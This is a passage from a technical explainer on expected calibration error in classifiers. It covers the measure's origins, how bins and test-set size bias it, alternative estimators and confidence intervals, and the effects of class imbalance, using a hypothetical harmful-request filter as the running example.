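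Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but don't rule it out. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, warn that when a new method lowers ECE, it can be hard to tell whether calibration improved or errors merely cancelled. Pooling test sets can also make errors cancel. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* has held-out parts with different cancer rates, so it computes ECE on each part and averages the results.

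Roelofs and colleagues also describe a version that compares each individual prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. In this version, errors in opposite directions can't cancel, but real differences between the cases in a bin count as miscalibration. With a single bin, the ten cases score 0.3, although the gap in either group is only 0.1.

### Where ECE came from and how researchers use it

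ECE summarizes a reliability diagram, which *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces to Murphy and Winkler's work of 1977. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced the name and the binned formula in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), to evaluate a new recalibration method for two-class problems. They used ten bins, and also defined the maximum calibration error (MCE), which is the largest gap in any bin. In one of their simulations, a classifier ranked the cases almost perfectly and was 99% accurate, but its ECE was 0.14 and its MCE was 0.35. Their method reduced these to 0.00 and 0.03.

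In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues brought ECE to classifiers with many classes. They grouped predictions into equal-width bins by confidence and compared each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. ECE was their main evidence that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated, and later work widely adopted their version. In 2022, Roelofs and colleagues described using 15 equal-width bins as the most popular way to measure calibration error.

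The 2015 and 2017 versions can disagree even when there are only two classes. In the ten cases, a 30% probability of harm means 70% confidence that the request is harmless, and three of the five requests given that probability are harmless. Confidence therefore exceeds accuracy by 0.1 in both groups, and the 2017 ECE is 0.1 even with a single bin. The 2017 formula can also give the lower value. The filter described earlier gives half of all requests a 90% probability of harm and the other half 10%, when the actual frequencies are 80% and zero. Its ECE is 0.1 by the 2015 formula but 0 by the 2017 one.

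Both versions of expected calibration error remain in use. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions*, a study of genetic mutations, compares the predicted probability of disease with its observed frequency in ten bins. *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, a study of clinical document coding, compares confidence with accuracy.

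Researchers now often report other measures alongside ECE. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes accuracy, ECE and NLL as the standard measures in nearly all work on Bayesian methods for fine-tuning language models. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) features ECE in its abstract, where the proposed method scores 0.010 against 0.044 to 0.102 for its rivals, but the paper also reports MCE, the Brier score and NLL.

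### A useless forecast can have an ECE of zero

The table compares the filter with the forecaster who knows only the base rate and says 60% for all ten cases.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter (separate bins) | 0.1 | 0.210 | 0.620 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 |

ECE ranks the constant forecast first, while both proper scores rank it second. The reason, according to *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, is that calibration errors are improper scores that do not account for refinement.

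A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has a true calibration error of zero, but so does one who always reports the base rate, so calibration error doesn't reward knowing more. On a small test set, reporting more detailed knowledge can even make the expected result worse. Suppose the true probabilities in the ten cases are 80% for one group of five and 40% for the other. A forecaster who states them has an expected ECE of about 0.15 if each group has its own bin, since the outcomes of five cases often differ from the true frequency by chance. Saying 60% throughout puts all ten cases in one bin, where chance has less effect, and the expected ECE is about 0.11. A forecaster judged by ECE would therefore do better to hide what they know, an incentive that proper scores remove.

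Reporting accuracy alongside ECE is common advice, and it would expose a forecaster who calls every request harmful. It doesn't expose a subtler version of the same trick, which Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning*, tried on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes. They took a trained image classifier and left its predicted classes alone, but replaced every confidence with a single number, the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 calibration images. They divided the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes. For comparison, they also applied temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method that divides the network's internal scores by one fitted number. The results on 40,000 test images were:

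| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.227 | 0.654 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.220 | 0.568 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.18% | 0.275 | 1.447 |

Constant confidence is the best of the three by accuracy and ECE. But it gives a blurred photograph the same confidence as a clear one, so nobody could use it to decide which images a person should check. The Brier score and NLL both show this problem, but two other calibration measures that Chidambaram and Ge tried did not, since each also gave 0.18%. Chidambaram and Ge note that several influential papers on calibration report only accuracy and ECE or close variants of ECE, though they don't dispute those papers' findings.

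### More than two classes

With three or more classes, researchers use at least three standards of calibration. Top-class calibration is the confidence calibration that Guo and colleagues measured. Class-wise calibration applies to the probability of each class separately. Full multiclass calibration requires that, among cases with the same predicted probabilities for all classes, each class occurs as often as its probability indicates.

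Suppose a filter sorts requests into harmless, violent and fraudulent. It gives each of 100 requests probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for those classes, and 60 turn out to be harmless, 10 violent and 30 fraudulent. The top-class ECE is 0, because the filter gives "harmless" a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time. But its probabilities for violence and fraud are each wrong by 0.2. Averaging the gaps over the three classes gives 0.133, and adding them up, as Berta and colleagues do for full calibration, gives 0.4. Top-class ECE would be enough for someone who acts only on the first-ranked class, but not for a team that handles violence and fraud differently or, in Nixon and colleagues' example, a doctor who cares about the second or third most likely disease.

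Full calibration is the strictest of the three standards and the hardest to test. If every probability is a multiple of 10%, there are 11 possible predictions with two classes, 66 with three and 92,378 with ten, so with many classes most predictions will have few or no test cases. Researchers therefore usually test one of the weaker standards. Chidambaram and Ge prove that, for a family of measures that includes squared error, the top-class error is never larger than the full error, so a low top-class error does not show that the full error is low.

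Nixon and colleagues proposed two class-wise measures. Static calibration error (SCE) bins the probabilities for each class separately, computes an ECE for each class and averages over the K classes:

SCE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk/n) |ȳ_bk − p̄_bk|

Here n_bk is the number of predictions for class k in bin b, and ȳ_bk is the share of those cases that belong to class k. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) does the same with equal-mass bins, which hold equal numbers of predictions, so they are narrow where predictions are dense.

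Authors do not always use these names in the same way. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes an adaptive ECE, which uses only the top class, from an adaptive SCE, which uses all classes. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) found that a widely used program for computing SCE doesn't follow the published definition. The program pools the classes instead of treating them separately, so errors in different classes can cancel.

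The choice of measure can change what an experiment seems to show. Nixon and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet classifier by histogram binning and measured its calibration error with and without separating the classes. Ordinary ECE fell by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but the class-by-class version fell by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. Some of the remaining 0.181 may be noise, since dividing the test images among a thousand classes leaves few in each. Still, histogram binning works by closing the gaps that ordinary ECE measures, so ordinary ECE was likely to overstate the improvement. They also ranked ten models of the same design by many calibration measures and compared the rankings, where a correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The average correlation was 0.43 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10, depending on the type of measure, and only 0.11 to 0.35 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

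### Tiny changes can cause large jumps

The true calibration error can change greatly when the predictions barely change, a fault that would remain even with unlimited test data. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a simple case. Suppose half of all requests are harmful and the filter rates every request 50% likely to be harmful. Its true calibration error is zero. Now suppose the developers adjust it to give harmful requests 50.01% and harmless ones 49.99%. Every request rated 50.01% is harmful and none rated 49.99% is, so each prediction is 0.4999 away from the actual frequency, and the true calibration error rises to 0.4999. The Brier score, meanwhile, improves slightly, from 0.2500 to 0.2499.

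The jump occurs because the definition compares each exact prediction with how often the predicted outcome occurs among the requests given that prediction. When all the requests share one prediction, it averages the harmful and harmless ones together. If their predictions differ even slightly, it evaluates the two groups separately.

Binning does not solve this problem. With an odd number of equal-width bins, 49.99% and 50.01% both fall into the middle bin and ECE is 0, but with an even number, 50% is a boundary between bins and ECE is 0.4999. The example is artificial, but Błasiok and colleagues expect a similar problem with neural networks, which are likely to give nearly every input a different probability. They think the true calibration error probably makes such networks look much further from calibrated than they are.

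Their alternative is the distance from calibration, the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example it is 0.0001, because moving every prediction back to 50% makes them calibrated. In general, the distance depends on the inputs as well as the predictions and outcomes, since the nearest calibrated classifier might give different probabilities to requests that the filter scores the same. Błasiok and colleagues prove that predictions and outcomes alone can determine the distance only roughly. Up to constant factors, the same test results might be compatible with distances of both 0.01 and 0.1.

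Smooth calibration error is a measure that evaluators can compute from predictions and outcomes, and it stays close to the lower end of that range. It is the largest value of

E[w(p̂)(Y − p̂)]

over all weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1 in either direction. Without the limit on slope, w could jump from −1 to 1 at 50%, and the largest value would be the true calibration error. With the limit, 49.99% and 50.01% must receive almost the same weight, so their errors nearly cancel and the result is about 0.00005.

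The limit also changes the measure's scale. In the ten cases, treated as a whole population, the weights at 30% and 90% can differ by at most 0.6, so smooth calibration error is 0.03, even though the forecasts in both groups are off by 0.1. Like expected calibration error, it measures only calibration, so the forecaster who always says 60% still gets zero.

A related measure called SmoothECE averages errors over neighbouring predictions instead of using bins. Lane explains that the width of the neighbourhood is set equal to the resulting error, so the user doesn't have to choose it. The same approach can produce a reliability diagram without bins. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) used one to check a binned diagram and found that the two mostly agreed.

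Błasiok and colleagues suggest that people who still use bins add the bin width to ECE. If the test set is large enough, the sum is an upper limit on the distance from calibration. With a single bin of width 1, the ten cases would score 0 + 1 = 1, so the cancellation could no longer be mistaken for good calibration.

### The case for keeping ECE

ECE is in units of probability, so a reader who has never heard of a scoring rule can understand "wrong by five percentage points on average", whereas a Brier score of 0.210 can't be interpreted without a comparison. ECE also measures only calibration, while the Brier score and NLL combine calibration error with refinement error.

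The jumps can also be useful. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, argue that people often act on thresholds, so a tiny change in a probability can reverse a decision. In their example, a forecaster gives rain a 50.01% chance on days that turn out dry and 49.99% on days that turn out wet. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% will be wrong every day. Smooth calibration error is almost zero for these forecasts, but the true calibration error is 0.5001, which much better reflects how badly they mislead that person.

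The true calibration error also limits how much people can lose by trusting the probabilities. If the payoff from a decision lies between 0 and 1, someone who acts as if the predictions were correct loses, on average, at most twice the true calibration error compared with the best possible use of the same predictions (Gopalan and Hu, 2025, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*). Hartline and colleagues state the limit without the factor of two, but their own example exceeds that limit. With a payoff of 1 for each right decision, following the forecasts earns 0 and doing the opposite earns 1, so the loss is 1, about twice the true calibration error of 0.5001.

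A high calibration error doesn't necessarily cause a large loss. Gopalan and Hu also prove that the loss in the worst decision problem is at least the square of the error and can be close to that minimum. If the true calibration error is 0.1, the worst loss is between 0.01 and 0.2. These bounds apply to the true calibration error, so a binned ECE of zero that results from cancellation doesn't guarantee a small loss.

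### What to report with it

A report of ECE should include the Brier score or NLL, because accuracy alone would not reveal a classifier that achieves a low ECE by giving every prediction the same confidence. It should also state whether the ECE is top-class or class-wise, the number and type of bins, and the number of test cases.

ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. It uses absolute gaps, so it is the same whether a classifier overstates or understates every probability by 0.1. A reliability diagram shows the difference. Berta and colleagues also show how to split the true calibration error exactly into overconfidence and underconfidence, and estimate each part separately. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* instead fits a recalibration curve, which needs no bins, and reports its slope. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence.

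Chidambaram and Ge recommend choosing the calibration measure to match the score. For the Brier score, that means averaging squared gaps instead of absolute ones, which gives the calibration term of 0.010 in the ten cases. The ECE of 0.1 is easier to explain to users, but subtracting it from the Brier score would give a meaningless number.

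## How much does expected calibration error depend on the bins and the size of the test set?

Expected calibration error (ECE) can change severalfold with the number of bins or test cases, even if the classifier stays the same. Wide bins make ECE too low because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel. Using more bins reduces this cancellation but leaves fewer cases in each bin. The fewer cases a bin has, the more its accuracy tends to differ from its average confidence by chance, which makes ECE too high.

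### Wide bins hide miscalibration

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited test data, binned ECE can't exceed the true calibration error, whatever bins are used. Opposite errors within a bin can cancel, as they did in the ten-case example, but the bin's gap can't exceed the average size of the errors in it.

Kumar and colleagues' proof also shows that, with unlimited data, splitting the bins never lowers the expected calibration error. This holds when every new bin lies inside an old one, as when 10 equal-width bins become 20, but does not necessarily hold when 10 become 15.

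With only one bin, top-class ECE is the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove that the true top-class calibration error is at least this difference and at most the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which is the square root of the average squared gap. Several of the studies below measure squared gaps, so their figures tend to be higher than an ordinary ECE.

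No fixed number of bins guarantees a binned error close to the true error. For any set of bins, Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. All the predictions are close to 50%. In each bin, roughly the half of the requests with the lower predictions are all harmful, and the rest are all harmless. About half the requests in the bin are harmful, which matches the mean prediction, but each prediction is about 50 percentage points off. A real filter is unlikely to behave like this, because the frequency of harm would have to drop from 100% to 0% inside every bin.

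Milder cancellation may be common. Kumar and colleagues took an ImageNet classifier with 64.3% accuracy and used 20,000 images to recalibrate its confidence, 5,000 to choose equal-mass bins and 25,000 to measure the error. The root-mean-square gap was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Ordinary ECE also rose with the number of bins. On CIFAR-10, where they measured the error on 8,000 images, ordinary ECE was too noisy to show a clear pattern. Chance gaps also grow with the number of bins, so such a rise is evidence of hidden miscalibration only if it is larger than chance would produce.

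### Few cases per bin create gaps by chance

Suppose the filter is perfectly calibrated, and evaluators sort n test requests into B equal-mass bins, so that each bin holds n/B requests. We can work out roughly what ECE to expect:

1. Each outcome differs from its prediction p by a random amount with mean zero and variance p(1 − p).
2. The gap in a bin is the average of n/B of these differences, so its variance is p(1 − p)B/n.
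3. If the gap follows a normal distribution, its average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation.
4. Every bin has the same weight, so averaging over the bins doesn't change the result.

This gives

expected ECE ≈ √(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)B/n)

For predictions near 80%, the formula gives these values for a filter whose true calibration error is zero:

| Bins | 200 test cases | 1,000 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
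|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| 15 | 0.087 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.160 | 0.071 | 0.023 |

To halve the chance level, evaluators need four times as many test cases or a quarter of the bins.

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent, that the bins were placed without using the labels, and that p(1 − p) is the same in every bin. If the predictions vary, √(p(1 − p)) should be averaged over the bins, but this often makes little difference. The average is 0.39 for predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, compared with 0.40 when every prediction is 80%.

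The normal approximation is accurate only when each bin has enough cases, and it needs more when p is close to 0 or 1. With 200 cases, 15 bins and predictions near 80%, it gives an expected calibration error of 0.087, while an exact binomial calculation gives 0.089. With predictions near 99%, the approximation gives 0.022 and the exact calculation gives 0.018.

Evaluators can avoid most of these approximations by simulation. They keep the filter's predictions, draw artificial labels with those probabilities, compute ECE with the usual bins and repeat this a thousand times. The average ECE is the chance level for that filter and test set.

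Comparing ECEs from test sets of different sizes is misleading because the chance level falls as the test set grows. With 15 bins and predictions near 80%, a perfectly calibrated filter would have an average ECE of about 0.12 on 100 test requests and about 0.017 on 5,000.

### Real miscalibration can disappear in the noise

It might seem that evaluators could subtract the chance level from the measured ECE to get the true error. That doesn't work, because chance gaps and real gaps don't simply add up. If a bin has a real gap of δ, chance sometimes enlarges it and sometimes shrinks it, and the two effects largely cancel once δ is big compared with the noise. If s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the expected absolute gap is

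s√(2/π) e^(−δ²/2s²) + δ[1 − 2Φ(−δ/s)]

The table applies this to a filter that overstates every probability by the same amount. There are 15 equal-mass bins, and the actual frequency of harm in each is 80%.

| True calibration error | Expected ECE, 200 cases | Expected ECE, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.087 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.096 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.121 | 0.100 |

With 10,000 cases, ECE is almost exactly right for the two miscalibrated filters. With 200, a true error of five percentage points raises the expected ECE by less than one point. About 95% of tests with 200 cases would give the perfectly calibrated filter an ECE between roughly 0.05 and 0.12, so a result of 0.096 is weak evidence of miscalibration. Subtracting 0.087 would suggest an error of 0.009, but the true error could easily be 0.05.

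### Simulations based on real classifiers

Roelofs and colleagues measured these effects under more realistic conditions. They started from the outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four network designs and three datasets. For each classifier, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidence and another to its accuracy at each level of confidence. From these two curves they could calculate a true calibration error and generate artificial test sets of any size. For each size, they generated 1,000 test sets and compared the average estimate with the true error. They used 15 bins and root-mean-square gaps.

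The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated classifiers and generally shrank as the true error grew, as the calculation above suggests. With 200 cases and equal-width bins, an average estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the classifier's confidence was distributed. Even with 5,000 cases, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated classifier could be two percentage points too high.

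They also tested how often an evaluator would detect miscalibration if 5% of perfectly calibrated classifiers were allowed to trigger false alarms. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, evaluators could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

Equal-mass bins had a smaller bias than equal-width bins on all three datasets. The difference was clearest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the classifiers gave most images a confidence close to 100%. Equal-width bins therefore put most images in the top bin and only a few in each of the others, so the averages in those other bins are unreliable.

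When the gaps are squared, those sparse bins add a surprising amount of noise. A bin with n_b of the n cases has weight n_b/n, and chance alone gives it an expected squared gap of p(1 − p)/n_b, so it adds p(1 − p)/n to the total however few cases it holds. A nearly empty bin around 50% therefore adds far more noise than a full one around 99%. Equal-mass bins avoid this by placing most of the boundaries where most of the predictions are.

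The choice of estimator can also change which recalibration method developers use. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues chose between histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. They then checked whether the method with the lowest measured error was also the best according to their fitted curves. Choosing by standard ECE gave the best method for three of the ten classifiers, about what random choice would achieve. Choosing by their own estimator, described below, gave the best method for seven. Ten classifiers is a small sample, and the fitted curves are also estimates, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

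### How many bins to use

Fifteen bins is a convention, but no single number suits every test set. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that gave the lowest bias grew with the size of the test set and also depended on the classifier. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the best number was four or fewer.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive a rule for how the number should grow. They bound the two errors separately and add the bounds. For equal-width bins, the expected difference between ECE and the true calibration error is at most

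(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n)

The first term bounds the miscalibration that binning can hide, and falls as B grows. The second bounds the effect of chance and grows with √(B/n), like the chance level derived above. Their sum is smallest when B is proportional to n^(1/3), so the best number of bins doubles when the test set becomes eight times as large. The same rule holds for equal-mass bins.

Futami and Fujisawa assume that there are two classes and that the predictions vary continuously. They also assume that when the prediction changes, the actual frequency of positive cases changes by at most L times as much. This rules out the sudden jumps in Kumar and colleagues' example.

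The rule gives the rate at which the number of bins should grow with the test set, but not the number itself, because L is unknown. If L is 1, as it is for a perfectly calibrated classifier, minimizing the bound gives about 13 bins for 200 cases and 49 for 10,000. However, the bound describes the worst case, and at 200 cases it allows an error of 0.45, which is too large for the bound to be informative. For a filter that is nearly calibrated, the simulations suggest using far fewer than 13 bins.

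With the best number of bins, the bound falls only in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many test cases. Futami and Fujisawa show that their bound for binned ECE doesn't improve on this rate even when the actual frequencies follow a smoother curve.

### Correcting for chance

For squared gaps, there is a simple correction, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology. The variance of the observed frequency in a bin can be estimated from the bin itself, so evaluators subtract it:

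squared calibration error ≈ Σ_b (n_b/n) [(ȳ_b − p̄_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1)]

Here p̄_b is the mean prediction in bin b and ȳ_b is the share of positive cases.

In the ten-case example, 80% of one group of five and 40% of the other were harmful, and the squared gap is 0.01 in both groups. The correction subtracts 0.8 × 0.2/4 = 0.04 in the first group and 0.4 × 0.6/4 = 0.06 in the second, so the average over the two groups falls from 0.01 to −0.04. A squared error can't be negative, so the sensible estimate is zero. With only five cases in each group, gaps of ten percentage points are no evidence of miscalibration.

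Kumar and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the amount of test data needed to estimate a binned classifier's squared calibration error. Estimating it to within 50% of its true value takes a number of cases roughly proportional to the number of bins without the correction, but roughly proportional to the square root of the number of bins with it. Using four times as many bins would therefore require about four times as many cases without the correction and only about twice as many with it.

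In a test on CIFAR-10, the calibration error measured on 7,000 images served as the true value for judging estimates from repeated smaller samples. Corrected estimates were closer to that value than uncorrected ones, especially with 100 bins or small samples. With ten bins the results were mixed, though the correction avoided very bad estimates.

Ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, and Kumar and colleagues found no simple formula for its bias. They suggest estimating the bias by simulation, which means taking the observed frequency in each bin as the true one, adding random noise of the appropriate size, and measuring how much ECE rises on average. Subtracting that rise from the original ECE also brought the estimates closer to the truth on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

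No proof supports the method, and it corrects too little when a classifier is well calibrated, because it counts gaps between confidence and accuracy that arose by chance as real and then adds more noise to them. Under the normal approximation, it removes only about 40% of the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier is expected to show by chance. With 200 cases and 15 bins, the expected ECE would fall from 0.087 to about 0.051.

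Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data instead. Their estimator, the monotonic sweep, starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until the observed frequency drops from one bin to the next, then goes back to the previous number of bins. They reason that a classifier should be right at least as often when it is more confident, so a drop probably comes from noise and indicates that the bins have become too small.

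In their simulations of realistic classifiers, the sweep's average absolute bias was about 30% smaller than that of the corrected formula with 15 equal-mass bins. For perfectly calibrated classifiers, the corrected formula was better because the sweep tends to choose too many bins. Recent papers on language models have used the sweep, including *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), which uses it for all its calibration measurements.

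These corrections bring the estimate closer to the binned error that unlimited data would give. That binned error may still be below the true error, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel out, and none of the corrections can account for this.

### Comparing neighbouring predictions

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, estimate the squared calibration error without bins. To compute their measure, rankECE, they sort the test cases by prediction, multiply each case's error, y − p, by the next case's error, and divide the sum of the products by n.

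Suppose the filter rates two neighbouring requests 80% likely to be harmful. If 80% is correct, both are harmful with probability 64%, and the product of the errors is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Exactly one is harmful with probability 32%, which gives 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16. Neither is harmful with probability 4%, which gives (−0.8) × (−0.8) = 0.64. The average product is zero, so chance doesn't bias this estimate upwards the way it biases ECE. If only 60% of such requests are harmful, each error averages −0.2 and the average product is 0.04, the square of the gap between 80% and 60%.

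Neighbours usually have slightly different predictions, so the estimate isn't exact. Chatterjee and Barber prove that its expected value lies between zero and the true squared error. The shortfall is at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the calibration gap rises and falls as the prediction goes from 0 to 1. If the gap changes gradually, V is small and the shortfall is negligible with a few hundred cases. If the gap oscillates rapidly, the estimate can be close to zero while the true error is large.

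Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Chatterjee and Barber adapt an earlier proof that no estimator can be accurate for every possible pattern of outcomes, however large the test set. If the classifier's predictions can take any value in a range around 50%, then for some patterns the average estimate of the squared error is off by 0.125, or very nearly, whichever estimator is used. This is because a finite test set can't distinguish a frequency of 50% from one that switches rapidly between 0% and 100% when no two cases share a prediction.

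An estimate without upward bias can still be noisy when test data are scarce. Chatterjee and Barber also provide a test for perfect calibration whose false-alarm rate is guaranteed at any sample size. With 200 predictions near 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the filter fails the test only if rankECE exceeds about 0.056, which corresponds to a typical gap of 24 percentage points. With 10,000 predictions, the threshold corresponds to a gap of eight points. The guarantee makes this test cautious, and they also provide a second version that is valid for large samples.

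### Cross-validation with V-ECE

Berta and colleagues estimate the true calibration error itself, in absolute gaps, with a method called V-ECE. It relies on the fact that evaluators don't need to know the actual frequency at each prediction. They only need to know whether the prediction is too high or too low. For two classes, the procedure is:

1. Divide the test set into five parts.
2. Fit a recalibration function on four of them.
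3. For each case in the remaining part, check whether the function raises or lowers the prediction. Record y − p if it raises it and p − y if it lowers it.
4. Repeat this for each of the five parts and average the recorded values.

Suppose the filter predicts a 90% chance of harm for each request in a group, and 80% of them are harmful. If the function lowers the prediction, each harmful request contributes −0.1 and each harmless one 0.9, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.10, the true gap. The average is the same whether the function lowers 90% to 80% or to 60%. If it wrongly raises the prediction, the average is −0.10. Mistakes about the direction can therefore only lower the expected estimate. They have little effect where the filter is nearly calibrated, because the gap is small, and they are less likely where it is badly calibrated.

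Ordinary binned ECE is biased upward because it in effect fits a recalibration function, the observed frequency in each bin, and then measures how far the predictions are from it on the same cases. Random patterns in the labels therefore count as miscalibration. V-ECE prevents this bias with cross-validation, scoring each case using a direction of miscalibration determined from the labels of other cases.

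To test the method, Berta and colleagues needed classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. They took predictions from 176 two-class classifiers and 168 with more classes, all trained on tabular data. For each classifier, they used a separate model to learn how often the classifier's predictions came true, then drew three new sets of labels with those frequencies. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 cases.

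The median true error of the two-class classifiers was 0.012, which equals the chance level for 10,000 cases, 15 bins and predictions near 80%, so the error was hard to estimate even with large test sets. Most of the estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data, as binned ECE does, overestimated it on 69% to 98% of the draws. The variants of V-ECE, which differ in their recalibration function, overestimated it on 13% to 34%.

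An estimator can be too high less often without being more accurate. For absolute gaps with two classes, the default version of V-ECE was statistically tied in accuracy with ordinary ECE computed from 15 equal-mass bins, though it was significantly more accurate than ECE with equal-width bins. A version with a simpler, three-parameter recalibration function was slightly better than the default. Estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data were also better at ranking the eight two-class models trained on each dataset. With more than two classes, however, the default version was the most accurate of the five estimators tested.

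V-ECE tends to be too low. Its median estimate was 84% of the true error with two classes and 72% with more than two. For squared errors, it was 37% and 30%. A low value is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration than it appears. With two classes, the default version was off by an average of about 30% of the average true error.

V-ECE can also be negative. Berta and colleagues replace negative values with zero, which they did for 83 of the 528 two-class draws. This always brings a negative estimate closer to the true error, but it can make the average estimate slightly too high when the true error is small.

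Berta and colleagues prove that some bias is inevitable, using the example of a filter that rates every request 50% likely to be harmful. If a fraction θ of requests is actually harmful, the true calibration error is |θ − 0.5|, which has a corner at θ = 0.5. The average value of any estimate based on n labels is a polynomial in θ, and polynomials have no corners, so no estimator can be right on average for every θ.

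The benchmark also has limits. The "true" frequencies came from a fitted model and may be rougher than real ones, many of the two-class classifiers were already well calibrated, and the results may not carry over to images or text. Every test set had at least 915 cases, so the benchmark provides no evidence about test sets of 100 or 200.

### Confidence intervals

A single estimate of calibration error doesn't show how far chance could have moved it. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) construct an interval for the squared calibration error from a version of the estimate that corrects for chance. As the test set size n grows, the estimate's random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a miscalibrated classifier, but faster for a calibrated one. Sun and colleagues therefore build an interval for the miscalibrated case and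 also include zero whenever the estimate is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration.

In their simulations, the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended and were shorter than those from two general-purpose methods. The theory assumes a large test set and actual frequencies that change smoothly with the predictions, so the stated coverage is only approximate when the test set is small.

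Many calibration studies instead use the bootstrap, in which they draw new test sets from the original one with replacement and measure how much the ECE varies among them. Kumar and colleagues used it in their ImageNet experiment. Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should, especially for classifiers with little calibration error. The original ECE already includes gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance, and resampling adds more, so the whole interval can lie above the true error.

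Sun and colleagues suggest that if the interval includes zero, developers can argue that the test data are consistent with a calibrated model. This claim is weak when the test set is small, because the interval for a badly calibrated filter could also include zero. The upper end of the interval is more useful to someone who has to rely on the probabilities, because it indicates how large the calibration error could be without contradicting the data.

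## What does class imbalance do to these measures?

Most chatbot users want nothing harmful, so a realistic base rate of harmful requests for the filter might be 1%. When one class is this rare, the Brier score and ECE are close to zero for both good forecasts and many bad ones, and the measured values depend on a handful of positive cases. Developers often respond by balancing the training data, which distorts the predicted probabilities.

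### A tenfold error that barely shows

Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful and that a forecaster gives every request the same probability. With unlimited test data, the three measures would be:

| Probability given to every request | Brier score | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 0.00990 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.00998 | 0.070 | 0.009 |
| 0% | 0.01000 | infinite | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.01800 | 0.127 | 0.090 |

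When the true risk of harm is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% is ten times too low, but it raises the Brier score by only 0.8%. The correct forecast scores 0.0099, and the error adds its square, 0.009² = 0.000081. The ECE is the absolute gap between 0.1% and 1%, or 0.009, which most readers would take for excellent calibration. Even a forecast of 0%, which rules out harm altogether, has an ECE of only 0.010.

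NLL rises by 25% because it depends on the ratio between probabilities. Dividing the probability of harm by ten adds ln 10 = 2.303 to the penalty for each harmful request. Harmful requests are 1% of the total, so this adds 0.023 to the average. Slightly higher confidence about the harmless requests subtracts 0.009, which leaves an increase of 0.014.

A tenfold overstatement is much easier to detect than a tenfold understatement. When the true rate is 1%, stating 10% raises the Brier score by 82% and NLL by 127%, because the error is nine percentage points rather than the 0.9 points that result from stating 0.1%.

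### Raw scores and skill scores

*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will succeed, points out that a forecaster who always states the base rate q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q). That is 0.25 when half the cases are positive and 0.0099 when 1% are. A filter that scores 0.009 when 1% of requests are harmful has therefore barely improved on the base rate, while one that scores 0.10 when half are harmful has improved on it much more, despite its higher score.

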